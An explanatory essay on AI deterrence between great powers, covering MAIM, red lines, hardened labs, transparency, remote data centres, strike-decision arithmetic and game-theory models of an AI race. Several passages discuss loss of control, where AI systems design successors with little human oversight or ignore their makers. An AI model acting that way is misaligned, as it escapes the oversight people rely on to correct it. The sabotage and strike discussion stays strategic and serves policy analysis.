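# Keeping an AI race between great powers stable: red lines, hardened AI labs, transparency and remote data centres

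## What is AI deterrence, and what are these measures meant to prevent?

AI deterrence is the use of threats by states to discourage each other from seeking a decisive advantage through artificial intelligence. Its vocabulary comes from nuclear strategy. Most of the current debate goes back to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, a supplier of training data. They expect that a great power would sabotage a rival's project if it saw the rival getting close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

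Sabotage of this kind is a preventive attack. It aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, and it comes before the rival has threatened to attack anyone. The attacker might use a missile, malicious code or a blackmailed engineer. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite a nuclear precedent. From 1960 to 1964, American officials debated whether to stop China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. They did not act, and China tested its first weapon in October 1964.

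### Why AI projects make large targets

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, means adjusting billions of numerical settings, called weights, over weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The chips constantly exchange results, so it helps to put them close together on fast connections. The research institute Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track the data centres that house these chips. Its *AI data centers* reports that they draw as much power as small cities and that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years.

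The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, third, at 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is slightly more than tripling each year.

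Frontier data centres cost tens of billions of dollars to build, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and few companies can afford them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024.

So an enemy can find these data centres from orbit, and their owners could not replace them quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add other weak points in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The sites are so big, and give off so much heat, that companies cannot easily put them underground. Security at most labs is lax. Hendrycks and Khoja also think the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years.

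However, Epoch AI also found that most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading labs, so a strike on one lab's flagship site would leave many chips intact elsewhere. The lab might not be able to get hold of them in time.

### What rivals are afraid of

The most discussed fear is domination. A state with sole control of superintelligence could use it to invent weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but they worry less about any particular weapon than about the leader fielding new breakthroughs faster than anyone could counter them, which might eventually undo nuclear deterrence. This is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines the term, roughly, as one state being able to get its way by every available means and keep that position indefinitely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an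 AI Race* (2026) cites Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who go further and hold that a superintelligence would have the powers people have traditionally ascribed to gods.

Leads in most technologies shrink, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a feedback loop that would make a lead in AI grow. Better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, and of other technologies, until the states behind have no practical way to catch up while the growth lasts. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the extreme case, in which fully autonomous AI systems build their successors, an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on how a temporary lead could become durable because AI helps to make smarter AI. Amodei's essays are public, so foreign intelligence services can read them too. Donald Trump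 has said "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Andreas Kluth's column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that a lead would be so decisive, partly because the United States and China seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a gap of months into one that can't be closed. Existing evidence can't settle this, since no one has run a recursion. But the risk of war depends less on whether a lead would be decisive than on whether governments believe it would be, because a government could bomb a data centre to stop a superintelligence that was never going to work.

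Promises may or may not calm the fear of domination. Hendrycks and Khoja think that an American promise to use AI peacefully would not reassure Russia, for instance. *Demonstrating Restraint* is more constructive. It gives the United States several options, including writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that govern a model's behaviour and using hardware mechanisms to avoid AI systems with certain capabilities.

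The other fear is that the rival loses control of what it builds. The damage would then spread beyond the rival's borders, so even its allies would have reason to interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger would be greatest during a recursion, when AI systems would have wide freedom to design their successors with little human oversight. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and they name both fears as motives for sabotage. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates an international halt to frontier AI development, so they are not neutral on this point. Many people in AI would consider loss of control less likely than they do.

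These fears call for different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. A sincere promise not to dominate anyone would not stop an AI system from ignoring its makers. Better methods of control would make a superintelligence safer to own and therefore more useful as a weapon. Barnett and Scher also point out that even if the United States and China could bind themselves not to seek dominance over each other, they might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons.

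### The MAIM argument, step by step

Hendrycks and colleagues begin with the fear that if a rival builds superintelligence, other states' survival is at risk whether the rival keeps control of it or loses control. A government can therefore conclude that a rival must not have superintelligence without first deciding whether it can be controlled, a technical question on which experts disagree. The argument is persuasive largely because it assumes only that superintelligence is possible fairly soon and that its effects would be enormous.

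The next claim is that states could act on this conclusion. Spies can find out what a rival is building. Saboteurs can then interfere covertly, hackers can attack openly, and as a last resort a state could bomb the data centres or threaten things unrelated to AI. Strategists call this ordering of steps from mild to severe an escalation ladder. States have a long record of sabotaging weapons programmes. Barnett and Scher list the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of those targets was a power on the scale of today's United States or China.

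A government considering a bid for dominance through AI must assume that rivals will disable the project before it nears completion. The bid would then cost a fortune and win nothing, so the government holds back, and so does its rival, which faces the same calculation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence therefore slows both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow the other and speed itself up.

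In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff arises by default once states recognise the position they are in, and they say explicitly that they are not advocating attacks. MAIM is therefore partly a description of how states will behave and partly a policy. Critics have objected that it invites premature strikes based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence invites such strikes, and that MAIM is meant to bring some order to a danger that already exists. That seems a fair defence of MAIM as a description, but it does not show that the policy would bring that order.

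The policy is to maintain the conditions for deterrence. Rivals must remain able to see and disrupt each other's AI projects, and they must understand each other's threats. Barnett and Scher express this requirement in terms of breakout time, which is how long a state would need to advance in secret beyond the permitted level of AI capability. Other states must be able to notice and respond before then.

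The argument is probably weakest where it assumes that the bid will fail because rivals can damage the project. If sabotage delays the leader by only a few months, the leader may still think the bid worth making.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is a play on mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the nuclear balance of the Cold War. Kluth cites Robert Oppenheimer's 1953 comparison of the two nuclear powers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Each side was deterred by the other's secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a surprise attack and still retaliate. Missile submarines are the standard example, because an attacker cannot find them all.

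When both sides have such forces, neither gains by attacking first, even in a crisis. This is called first-strike stability. Missile defences can undermine it, because a state with good enough defences might strike first and count on them to stop whatever missiles the victim had left. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

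Deterrence theory also distinguishes denial from punishment. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Thick concrete over a missile silo deters an attack in this way, because the missile may well survive. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but threatens retaliation, as when a nuclear power threatens to destroy an attacker's cities. Specialists often regard denial, where it is credible, as more stable than punishment and less likely to lead to escalation.

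MAD works by punishing a rival after an attack, while MAIM in its basic form works by denial, stopping a rival before it succeeds and perhaps before it has done anything most people would recognise as hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAD rests on retaliation and MAIM on preemption, and they compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The original paper's word, "preventive", fits better, because strategists usually reserve "preemption" for a strike against an enemy who is about to attack. Jason Ross Arnold makes the same contrast between MAD and MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

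Under MAD, a country retaliates against a nuclear attack, and Wildeford and Delaney count the clarity of that red line among the things that make MAD work. A government enforcing MAIM has to respond to research progress inside a rival's facilities, and to judge that progress while it is still incomplete. A nuclear power can wait as long as it sees no attack, but a government enforcing MAIM cannot be sure that waiting is safe. It could also misjudge the research and attack a project that was no threat.

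Hendrycks and Khoja claim that their version of deterrence has an advantage over retaliation, which requires knowing who attacked. Sabotage discourages a project even if its owner never learns who was responsible. That is true, but an owner who doesn't know may blame the wrong country.

Sabotage also threatens a state with a smaller loss than nuclear war does, since it would lose an AI project rather than its cities. In an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, argue from this that a state would lose about as much by giving up its own AI development as by having a rival wreck it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state would press on regardless of a robust response, and they answer that threats would still help. Rivals could tie them to the riskiest methods, such as a recursion,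 and so push the racing state towards safer ones. That state would also have to divert some spending from research to defences. Slowing and steering a race would be worthwhile, but this is a weaker claim than the original one, that threats would stop a race.

MAIM also would not have to last as long as MAD, which has gone on for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

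### Seven conditions for successful deterrence

Whether any deterrent works depends on more than the size of the threat. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), drew up a checklist from established work on the subject, including Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*. He illustrates the roles with Taiwan. The United States is the deterrer and China the state it wants to deter. The unwanted action is a large-scale military attack on the island, the start of such an attack is the red line, and the threat combines possible American military intervention with severe economic harm. In general terms, deterrence succeeds when:

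1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the deterrer is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that the deterrer would really do so, in spite of the costs to itself.
6. The threatened cost is greater than the net gain the rival expects from the action.
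7. The rival pays enough attention to costs and benefits for the threat to affect its choice.

The last condition requires only that leaders take consequences into account at all, not that they be perfectly rational. The third is open to dispute. American policy on Taiwan is deliberately ambiguous, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue from other cases, such as threats of nuclear retaliation for devastating cyberattacks, that a deterrent can work without an exact line announced in advance.

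### The four measures

The disaster these four measures are meant to prevent would probably unfold in stages. One government sees ambiguous signs that a rival is close to superintelligence, believes it has little time, and attacks the rival's data centre. If the data centre is near a city, the attack kills many people. The rival takes the attack for the start of a wider war and retaliates. The measures might interrupt this sequence at different points.

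Each side would signal its red lines in advance, stating which AI activities will bring a hostile response, so that nobody crosses a limit by accident or misreads a limited act of sabotage. Hardening would better protect labs, model weights and data centres from theft, sabotage and destruction. Transparency, for instance through inspections, would let each side see enough of the other's work to avoid acting on worst-case guesses. City avoidance would put the largest data centres far from population centres, so that an attack on them would kill fewer civilians.

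Hendrycks and colleagues support red lines, transparency and remote sites, but only limited hardening of AI labs. They want labs secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing dangerous models, but they oppose fortifying data centres against a superpower because, they argue, a rival that can no longer stop a project has lost its means of deterrence. Barnett and Scher also describe a narrow range within which security must fall, strong enough to keep out non-state actors but weak enough to let states watch and sabotage each other. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left.

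Several authors at RAND take the opposite view and want AI projects to be able to survive an attack, since a rival has less reason to strike something it cannot destroy. Both sides can cite a precedent from nuclear history. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty left cities exposed to attack, while submarines kept nuclear weapons safe, and strategists credit both with helping to prevent a first strike. A data centre that may hold a superintelligence is valuable and hard to move, like a city, but it may also be a source of overwhelming power, like a nuclear-armed submarine.

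## Would a great power attack a rival's AI projects, and could it succeed?

A government that fears a rival's AI project still has to decide whether attacking it would leave the government better off. A simple inequality, the strike condition, separates the parts of that decision. A preventive attack pays when

s × q × L > C

Here q is the chance that the feared outcome, such as domination by the rival, happens if nobody interferes, and L is the loss the government would suffer from it. An attack would prevent that outcome with probability s and would cause the government a loss of C, including from any retaliation. Nobody can measure these quantities, so in practice the decision depends on what leaders believe about them.

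Suppose, for illustration, that L is 100 and C is 30. A government that puts q at 0.2 and s at 0.3 expects an attack to reduce its expected loss by 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6, far less than C, so it holds back. If it later puts q at 0.8 and s at 0.6, the reduction is 48, which exceeds C and justifies an attack. Raising only q would give 24 and raising only s would give 12, neither of which is enough. With q at 0.2, even an attack that was certain to succeed would give only 20, so a government that thinks the danger this unlikely has no reason to attack, however exposed the rival's data centres are.

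This is a crude simplification of how governments decide. It also compares an attack only with doing nothing, but a worried government could instead negotiate, steal the rival's technology or speed up its own work.

Still, the condition helps explain the four measures. Red lines are meant to lower q, by persuading the rival to stop short of whatever others fear most, and hardening is meant to lower s. Transparency should make a government's estimate of q more accurate, which will reassure the government only if the rival's project is less threatening than it had thought. City avoidance is meant to save lives if an attack happens anyway, but it probably also lowers C, because a strike that kills few civilians gives less cause for retaliation.

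### What leaders would have to believe

Two researchers at RAND have examined these pressures in political rather than technical terms. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked what would happen to international stability if rapid progress continued towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI they mean AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. RAND has also published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter, quotes its main variables:

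- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well the various ways of preventing it would work
- what those ways would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether as war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger

The middle two are roughly s and C. The first and last both affect q and L. The last is easy to overlook, but a large shift in power frightens a government only if it expects the state gaining power to be hostile. Britain, for example, would presumably not bomb a data centre in Virginia, however capable the AI inside it.

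Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This fits poorly with the usual picture of MAIM, in which the state that is behind sabotages the leader.

A plausible reason is that a state that already has AGI has seen what AGI can do, so it is less uncertain about q. It might also use the AGI to make its attack more effective and to protect itself from retaliation. A lagging state would have to attack a stronger opponent on weaker evidence. If this is right, a lagging country's data centres may need at least as much protection as the leader's.

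The low estimate depends heavily on what leaders think AI will do. According to the passages Clark quotes, the odds of an attack are highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be fast, and that the first mover's lead will last. Leaders might then go to war if they also believed that an irreversible shift would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could prevent it without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway. Leaders would have to hold all these beliefs at once, which helps explain why the estimate is low. But most of the beliefs are about AI, so one alarming demonstration could change several of them together.

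Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. If belief in powerful AI makes war more likely, explaining powerful AI to leaders may be dangerous. He doesn't claim to have a solution. Silence seems a poor one, since AI companies advertise their ambitions, and leaders who had never thought about the subject might first encounter it in a crisis.

MIRI asks why, if AI is so threatening, states have not already gone beyond export controls to threats or sabotage. The most likely answer is that few leaders yet put q very high. Sabotage may also have happened without anyone announcing it.

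### Strikes on China as an American option

Most writers on MAIM imagine China attacking an American project. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes considers an American attack on a Chinese one. He supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting whether or when it will arrive, and works through four situations: both countries are pursuing it, one is about to achieve it, one has it, or both have it.

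If China made a surprise breakthrough, Stokes would have the American government consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, including strikes before China has finished it. The recommendations in CNAS's summary of the paper are more cautious. They include a scenario exercise on how and in what circumstances Washington might keep China from building AGI, and a diplomatic channel with China that covers AGI. This is one analyst's advice, not American policy, but Chinese planners can read it and may well raise their estimate of the danger of an American attack.

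Stokes also wants the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. Theft might give a government that fears domination much of what a strike would, with far smaller downsides. A supporter of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, even counts the theft of model weights as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. However, theft doesn't help a government that fears loss of control, because it leaves two states with a dangerous system instead of one.

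Much of the paper gives reasons to doubt that a strike would be worth it. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state with AGI would need to apply it to particular tasks, at a cost that compared well with other methods, and this would sometimes fail. The four situations might also blur together, leaving no clear moment to act. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for China's government but has not so far become the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley.

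### Whether the danger would come suddenly

Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks people in this debate generally exaggerate how abruptly superintelligence would arrive. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that it will emerge through many small steps, probably over a longer period than some advocates suggest. If so, no single moment would give anyone the chance to impose absolute dominance.

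He also expects progress to be uneven. AI might be far better than humans in some fields but progress more slowly in others, such as biology and strategic decision-making, where causes interact in complicated ways and chance plays a large part. Even where AI does well, the practical benefits take time, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to produce the goods. He thinks developers will probably need new approaches to training, so countries may reach different abilities by different routes. All of this would lower q, because a country behind in one field could be level or ahead in another and would have time to respond.

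Mazarr accepts that leaders might see things differently, and that their perceptions matter at least as much as the facts. He reports that, so far, American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. Most accounts of Chinese official thinking suggest that experts in China see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. He expects the real dangers, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a pathogen, to accumulate one by one, and bombing a rival's data centres would remedy few of them.

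Mazarr's account of how technologies spread is persuasive about factories and armies, which do change slowly, but less so about AI research, which needs little beyond chips, electricity and software. As Hendrycks and Khoja argue, a recursion in AI research could make a lead of months impossible to close. Mazarr concedes that his conclusion would change if a single profound threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence, and a recursion is the obvious candidate.

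The speed of AI progress also affects whether an attack is possible. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a survey of arguments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers how long AI might take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes months to years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could catch it unawares, but that would be surprising given how steady progress has been. The danger of an attack is therefore probably greatest at middling speeds, because a rival has little reason to strike if change is very slow and no time to do so if it is very fast.

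IAPS also gives a reason to doubt that even superintelligence would let one country dominate its rivals. It would be extremely hard to disable another country's nuclear arsenal before that country noticed and intervened. States can protect the systems that command nuclear weapons from disabling cyberattacks by keeping them physically disconnected from other networks. Leaders who trusted their own arsenals would have less to fear from a rival's AI and less reason to risk a war over it.

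### Could sabotage stop a project, or only delay it?

MIRI's David Abecassis doubts that a government could do more than slow its rival down, even if it decided that the danger was real. He goes through the main classes of attack.

Interfering with training is the least violent form of attack. Developers track a model's performance closely while they train it, so they may well notice a problem long before training is complete. They can then restart from the last good copy they saved. MIRI concludes that the attacker at best destroys the progress made since that copy.

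Malicious software can also damage machinery. The best-known example, the Stuxnet worm, attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI hardware is spread over many sites, comes in different designs and belongs to different companies, so defenders would probably detect and contain an attack before it reached most of the chips.

Missiles and other conventional weapons have the same coverage problem. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised this objection to the MAIM proposal in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). As Mazarr has since restated it, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

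Ending a large country's AI industry might well require hitting hundreds of targets. Interrupting one project that relies on a few very large sites would take far fewer strikes, at least until its owners found chips elsewhere. Defenders of MAIM usually have this smaller task in mind. A co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, argues that a recursion would use thousands of AI systems, probably take months, and be both visible and open to disruption. MIRI notes that others think a recursion could move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond.

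Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim would adapt. It could rebuild its data centres, move training to other sites or spread it across many, and better algorithms might reduce the need for any particular site. A determined military project might go underground. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with this last point because the sites are so large and give off so much heat. They are probably right about the largest projects, at least at first.

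A lasting setback is even harder to cause when the supply of chips is growing. If a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and deliveries continue on schedule after an attack, it would receive as many new chips over the next year as it owned on the day of the attack. Even if the attacker destroyed every chip, the country would regain its old total within a year, and after two years it would have three-quarters of what it would otherwise have had. These numbers are again invented, and a real attack would frighten investors and disrupt construction. Still, an attacker that could cut off new chips would do more lasting damage than one that destroyed only the existing ones, which may be why Hendrycks and Khoja put weight on the fragile supply chain for chips.

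An attack on the supply chain works best early, before the rival has most of the hardware it needs, because chips already installed keep running. But at that stage there is little evidence that the rival is close to anything dangerous. Later, the evidence improves but the attack is less likely to succeed. In the RAND commentary, Mazarr and his colleagues pointed out that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could use it to prevent the attack altogether.

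Suppose L is 100 and C is 30. A government might estimate s = 0.7 and q = 0.2 for an early attack, which makes sqL 14, and s = 0.2 and q = 0.9 for a late one, which makes it 18. Both are below C, so neither attack would be worthwhile. Halfway between, if s and q are both 0.6, sqL is 36, which is above C. A government that reasoned this way would feel most pressure to attack while the evidence was still mixed.

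The only observations of anything like this contest come from games. Abecassis has seen tabletop exercises called Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which players act for governments and other parties in an AI race. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress at a slower pace. MIRI had not yet seen a session in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. Abecassis acknowledges that the sample is limited. The result also depends on what the organisers and players assumed about sabotage, so it is weak evidence about real data centres and better evidence of how people behave when they believe that sabotage only delays AI development.

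### Why delay may be enough to cause an attack but not to deter a project

Sabotage that only delays a rival's AI project can still be very valuable to the attacker. If the attacker is only months behind, setting the rival back a year would let it overtake. Even an attacker that could not catch up might use the time to negotiate or to protect its nuclear forces.

MIRI argues that the prospect of mere delay is unlikely to deter a highly motivated state from bidding for world dominance if it thinks its survival is at stake. Suppose both governments believe that an attack has a 40 per cent chance of stopping the project. With q at 0.8, L at 100 and C at 30, the attacker expects to avoid a loss of 32, slightly more than C, so attacking is just worthwhile. The builder carries on because it sees a 60 per cent chance that its project will survive. Deterrence fails, and the attack goes ahead. This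 seems a more serious objection to MAIM than the claim that sabotage would be useless, because useless sabotage would give neither state a reason to start a fight.

The builder might still hold back if its leaders disliked risk. MIRI allows that a government could give up a gamble that looked good on average if it saw a high chance of losing an enormous investment or starting a war. Uncertainty about AI might make leaders more cautious, or it might lead them to assume the worst about their rival. A government may also let its private companies press ahead for fear that interfering would spoil its own chance of winning.

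Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats could still steer a rival away from the riskiest methods. This reply holds up fairly well if sabotage only delays a project, since losing even a year would be a reason to choose another method. But the threat has to be selective, because a developer that expects an attack whichever method it chooses might as well choose the fastest.

An attacker that wanted to stop a determined state, rather than steer it, would probably have to threaten something other than the AI project. MIRI expects MAIM to shift in this way from denial towards punishment, with threats to attack non-AI assets or begin general hostilities. Such threats would give the builder more to lose, but they would also raise the risk of a war that neither side could limit.

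### What would restrain the attacker

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the threat of retaliation can also deter sabotage. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project might therefore risk nuclear war, and a missile strike would probably be riskier still. China's leaders might prefer a chance of American domination to that risk.

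Attackers would also break an established norm. Training AI is now a normal commercial activity, and Wildeford and Delaney think that for MAIM to work, states would have to start treating large training runs or large data centres as acts of war. Iran's strikes on commercial data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 may have weakened the norm, though neither of the countries it hit has nuclear weapons.

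C depends greatly on the method. Secret interference with training has a low C and may never be discovered, but it does little damage. A missile strike could do much more damage and might start a war. In the strike condition, s and C therefore tend to rise together as attacks escalate. With q = 0.8 and L = 100 again, covert tampering with s = 0.1 and C = 5 is worth doing, because it saves 8. An open strike with s = 0.5 and C = 60 is not, because it saves only 40. A government with these beliefs would sabotage its rival repeatedly and never bomb it, which is roughly what happened in the tabletop exercises.

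Constant low-level interference in a rival's AI laboratories is less frightening than a war, but it could still lead to one. A government that discovers the interference may fear that something worse is coming. If covert methods stopped working, the attacker would have to give up or try something more violent.

### What two game-theory models add

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), also models mathematically what two rational governments would do. Two identical countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks. The model assumes that exactly one of them gets AGI first.

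The winner receives A and the loser a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of winning falls to x, which is less than a half. Once either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for such dangers as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. A country gains from accelerating against a cautious rival when

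(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is the value of the extra chance of winning. The table below gives one country's expected payoff for invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, which make the left side 16.

| The country's choice | Shared cost c | Rival keeps normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 10 | 60 | 34 |
| Accelerate | 10 | 66 | 50 |
| Normal pace | 30 | 60 | 14 |
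| Accelerate | 30 | 46 | 30 |

When c is 10, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and end up with 50 each, although they would have had 60 each if both had been cautious. When c is 30, each country does best by doing the same as its rival. Both can then remain cautious, but only if each trusts the other to do so. Fear of the rival is enough to start a race, even when both governments know that racing is the worse outcome.

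Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. If one country breaks an understanding, its rival can then punish it by accelerating from then on. This threat helps cooperation most when AGI probably won't arrive in the next round and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. Where the prize for winning outweighs the shared risk, the threat weakens as the expected number of remaining rounds shrinks. The model keeps the chance of AGI fixed from round to round, but in a real race that chance would presumably rise, making restraint hardest to maintain near the end.

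No country in this model can attack another. The risk of war appears only as part of c, a loss that both suffer if either accelerates. The countries also have identical information and interests, which the United States and China do not. So the model helps explain why states race, but it is of little direct use for judging whether they would bomb each other's data centres.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper (Root, 2026), begins with a single-round game between the United States and China in which sabotage is a possible choice. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but self-interest leads both sides to sabotage each other, which is the game's dominant equilibrium. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is meant to produce restraint, whereas in Root's game both sides carry it out.

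Root then adds repeated rounds, the option of a preemptive strike and destabilising "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable. His result for repeated rounds is hard to reconcile with Abraham and colleagues' finding that repetition can support cooperation. Such results depend on the payoffs and options that the modellers choose, and there are no past AGI races from which to estimate them.

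The two papers do agree that shared danger can encourage cooperation. When Root includes risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems, the two countries may find reasons to cooperate on nonproliferation. A high enough c has the same effect in the other model. Leaders who believe in powerful AI may therefore become more aggressive if they mainly fear the rival, or more cooperative if they mainly fear the technology. Abraham and colleagues add that, besides sharing a fear of the technology, each government would need a way to check that the other was holding back, because in every version of their game a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

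## Which step in AI development could serve as a red line?

Building a superintelligence would take many steps. Factories make advanced chips, companies gather the chips in data centres, and developers use them to train models, which then turn out to have new abilities. At some point AI systems might take over the research. A government that wants to warn off a rival could draw its red line at any of these steps.

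The first three conditions on MIRI's checklist concern the red line itself. A rival must be unable to reach the feared outcome without crossing it, other states must be able to monitor it, and governments must be able to communicate it clearly. The table gives rough judgements on five candidates, from the earliest step to the latest.

| Candidate line | Must a state cross it to reach superintelligence? | Can a rival monitor it? | Can governments state it clearly? |
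|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip fabrication | No, if it already has enough chips | Fairly easily, since few companies make the best chips | Yes, once they agree which chips count |
| Concentration of chips in data centres | Probably, with today's methods | Fairly easily, from orbit | Yes, as a number of chips or megawatts |
| Training-compute threshold | Less and less, as algorithms improve | Only roughly from outside | Yes, as a single number |
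| Tested dangerous capabilities | Probably, but tests may miss them | Hardly, without access to the model | Only if they agree on the tests |
| Intelligence recursion | Not necessarily, since people working with AI might get there | With difficulty, since it resembles ordinary AI research | In principle, but partial automation is hard to classify |

The early steps in AI development are easy to see, but a country can take them for ordinary reasons. Later steps are closer to what governments fear, but they happen inside software that other countries can't easily inspect.

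### The case for a line at recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the last step, intelligence recursion, as their main example. Only fully autonomous research counts, not today's practice of human researchers working with AI assistants. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, equivalent to a million researchers. The copies would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments, so the real gain would be much smaller, but even a tenfold speedup in AI development would fit a decade of progress into a year.

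Both of the fears behind MAIM are strongest for a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues think that even a fairly slow recursion might let one state outpace its rivals, and that loss of control is highly likely if anyone starts a full-speed recursion with existing safeguards. Engineers usually make a technology safe by testing it and fixing what goes wrong, but nobody could test the later stages of a recursion at full scale without risking disaster.

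A line at recursion would also leave most of the AI industry unaffected. A company could go on training larger models, selling chatbots and using AI to look for new drugs, as long as people still ran its research. A rival has less reason to defy a limit that restricts it so little. Hendrycks and Khoja contrast recursion with "AGI", which they consider too vacuous a threshold to shape anyone's expectations. They think disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival state had a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation by themselves.

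### How much warning a recursion would give

MIRI's David Abecassis objects that a state that waited for a recursion would be reacting at the last possible moment. Letting AI write software by itself is normal commercial use, and the step from there to a decisive weapon, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal, might be very short. He thinks it would be practically impossible for other states to watch closely enough and respond quickly enough.

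Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have plenty of time to disrupt the recursion.

Even if a recursion lasts long enough for a rival to respond, the leader could gain a large advantage in the meantime. Suppose that one country is six months ahead and starts a recursion that makes its research ten times as fast. If its rival needs three months to detect this, confirm it and decide what to do, the leader makes 30 months of progress at the old pace while the rival makes three. The lead grows from six months to 33. Sabotage could then stop the recursion, but the leader might well keep the models and methods it had already produced. With a twofold speedup, the same delay would increase the lead to only nine months. The usefulness of a recursion as a red line therefore depends on its speed as well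 as on how long it lasts.

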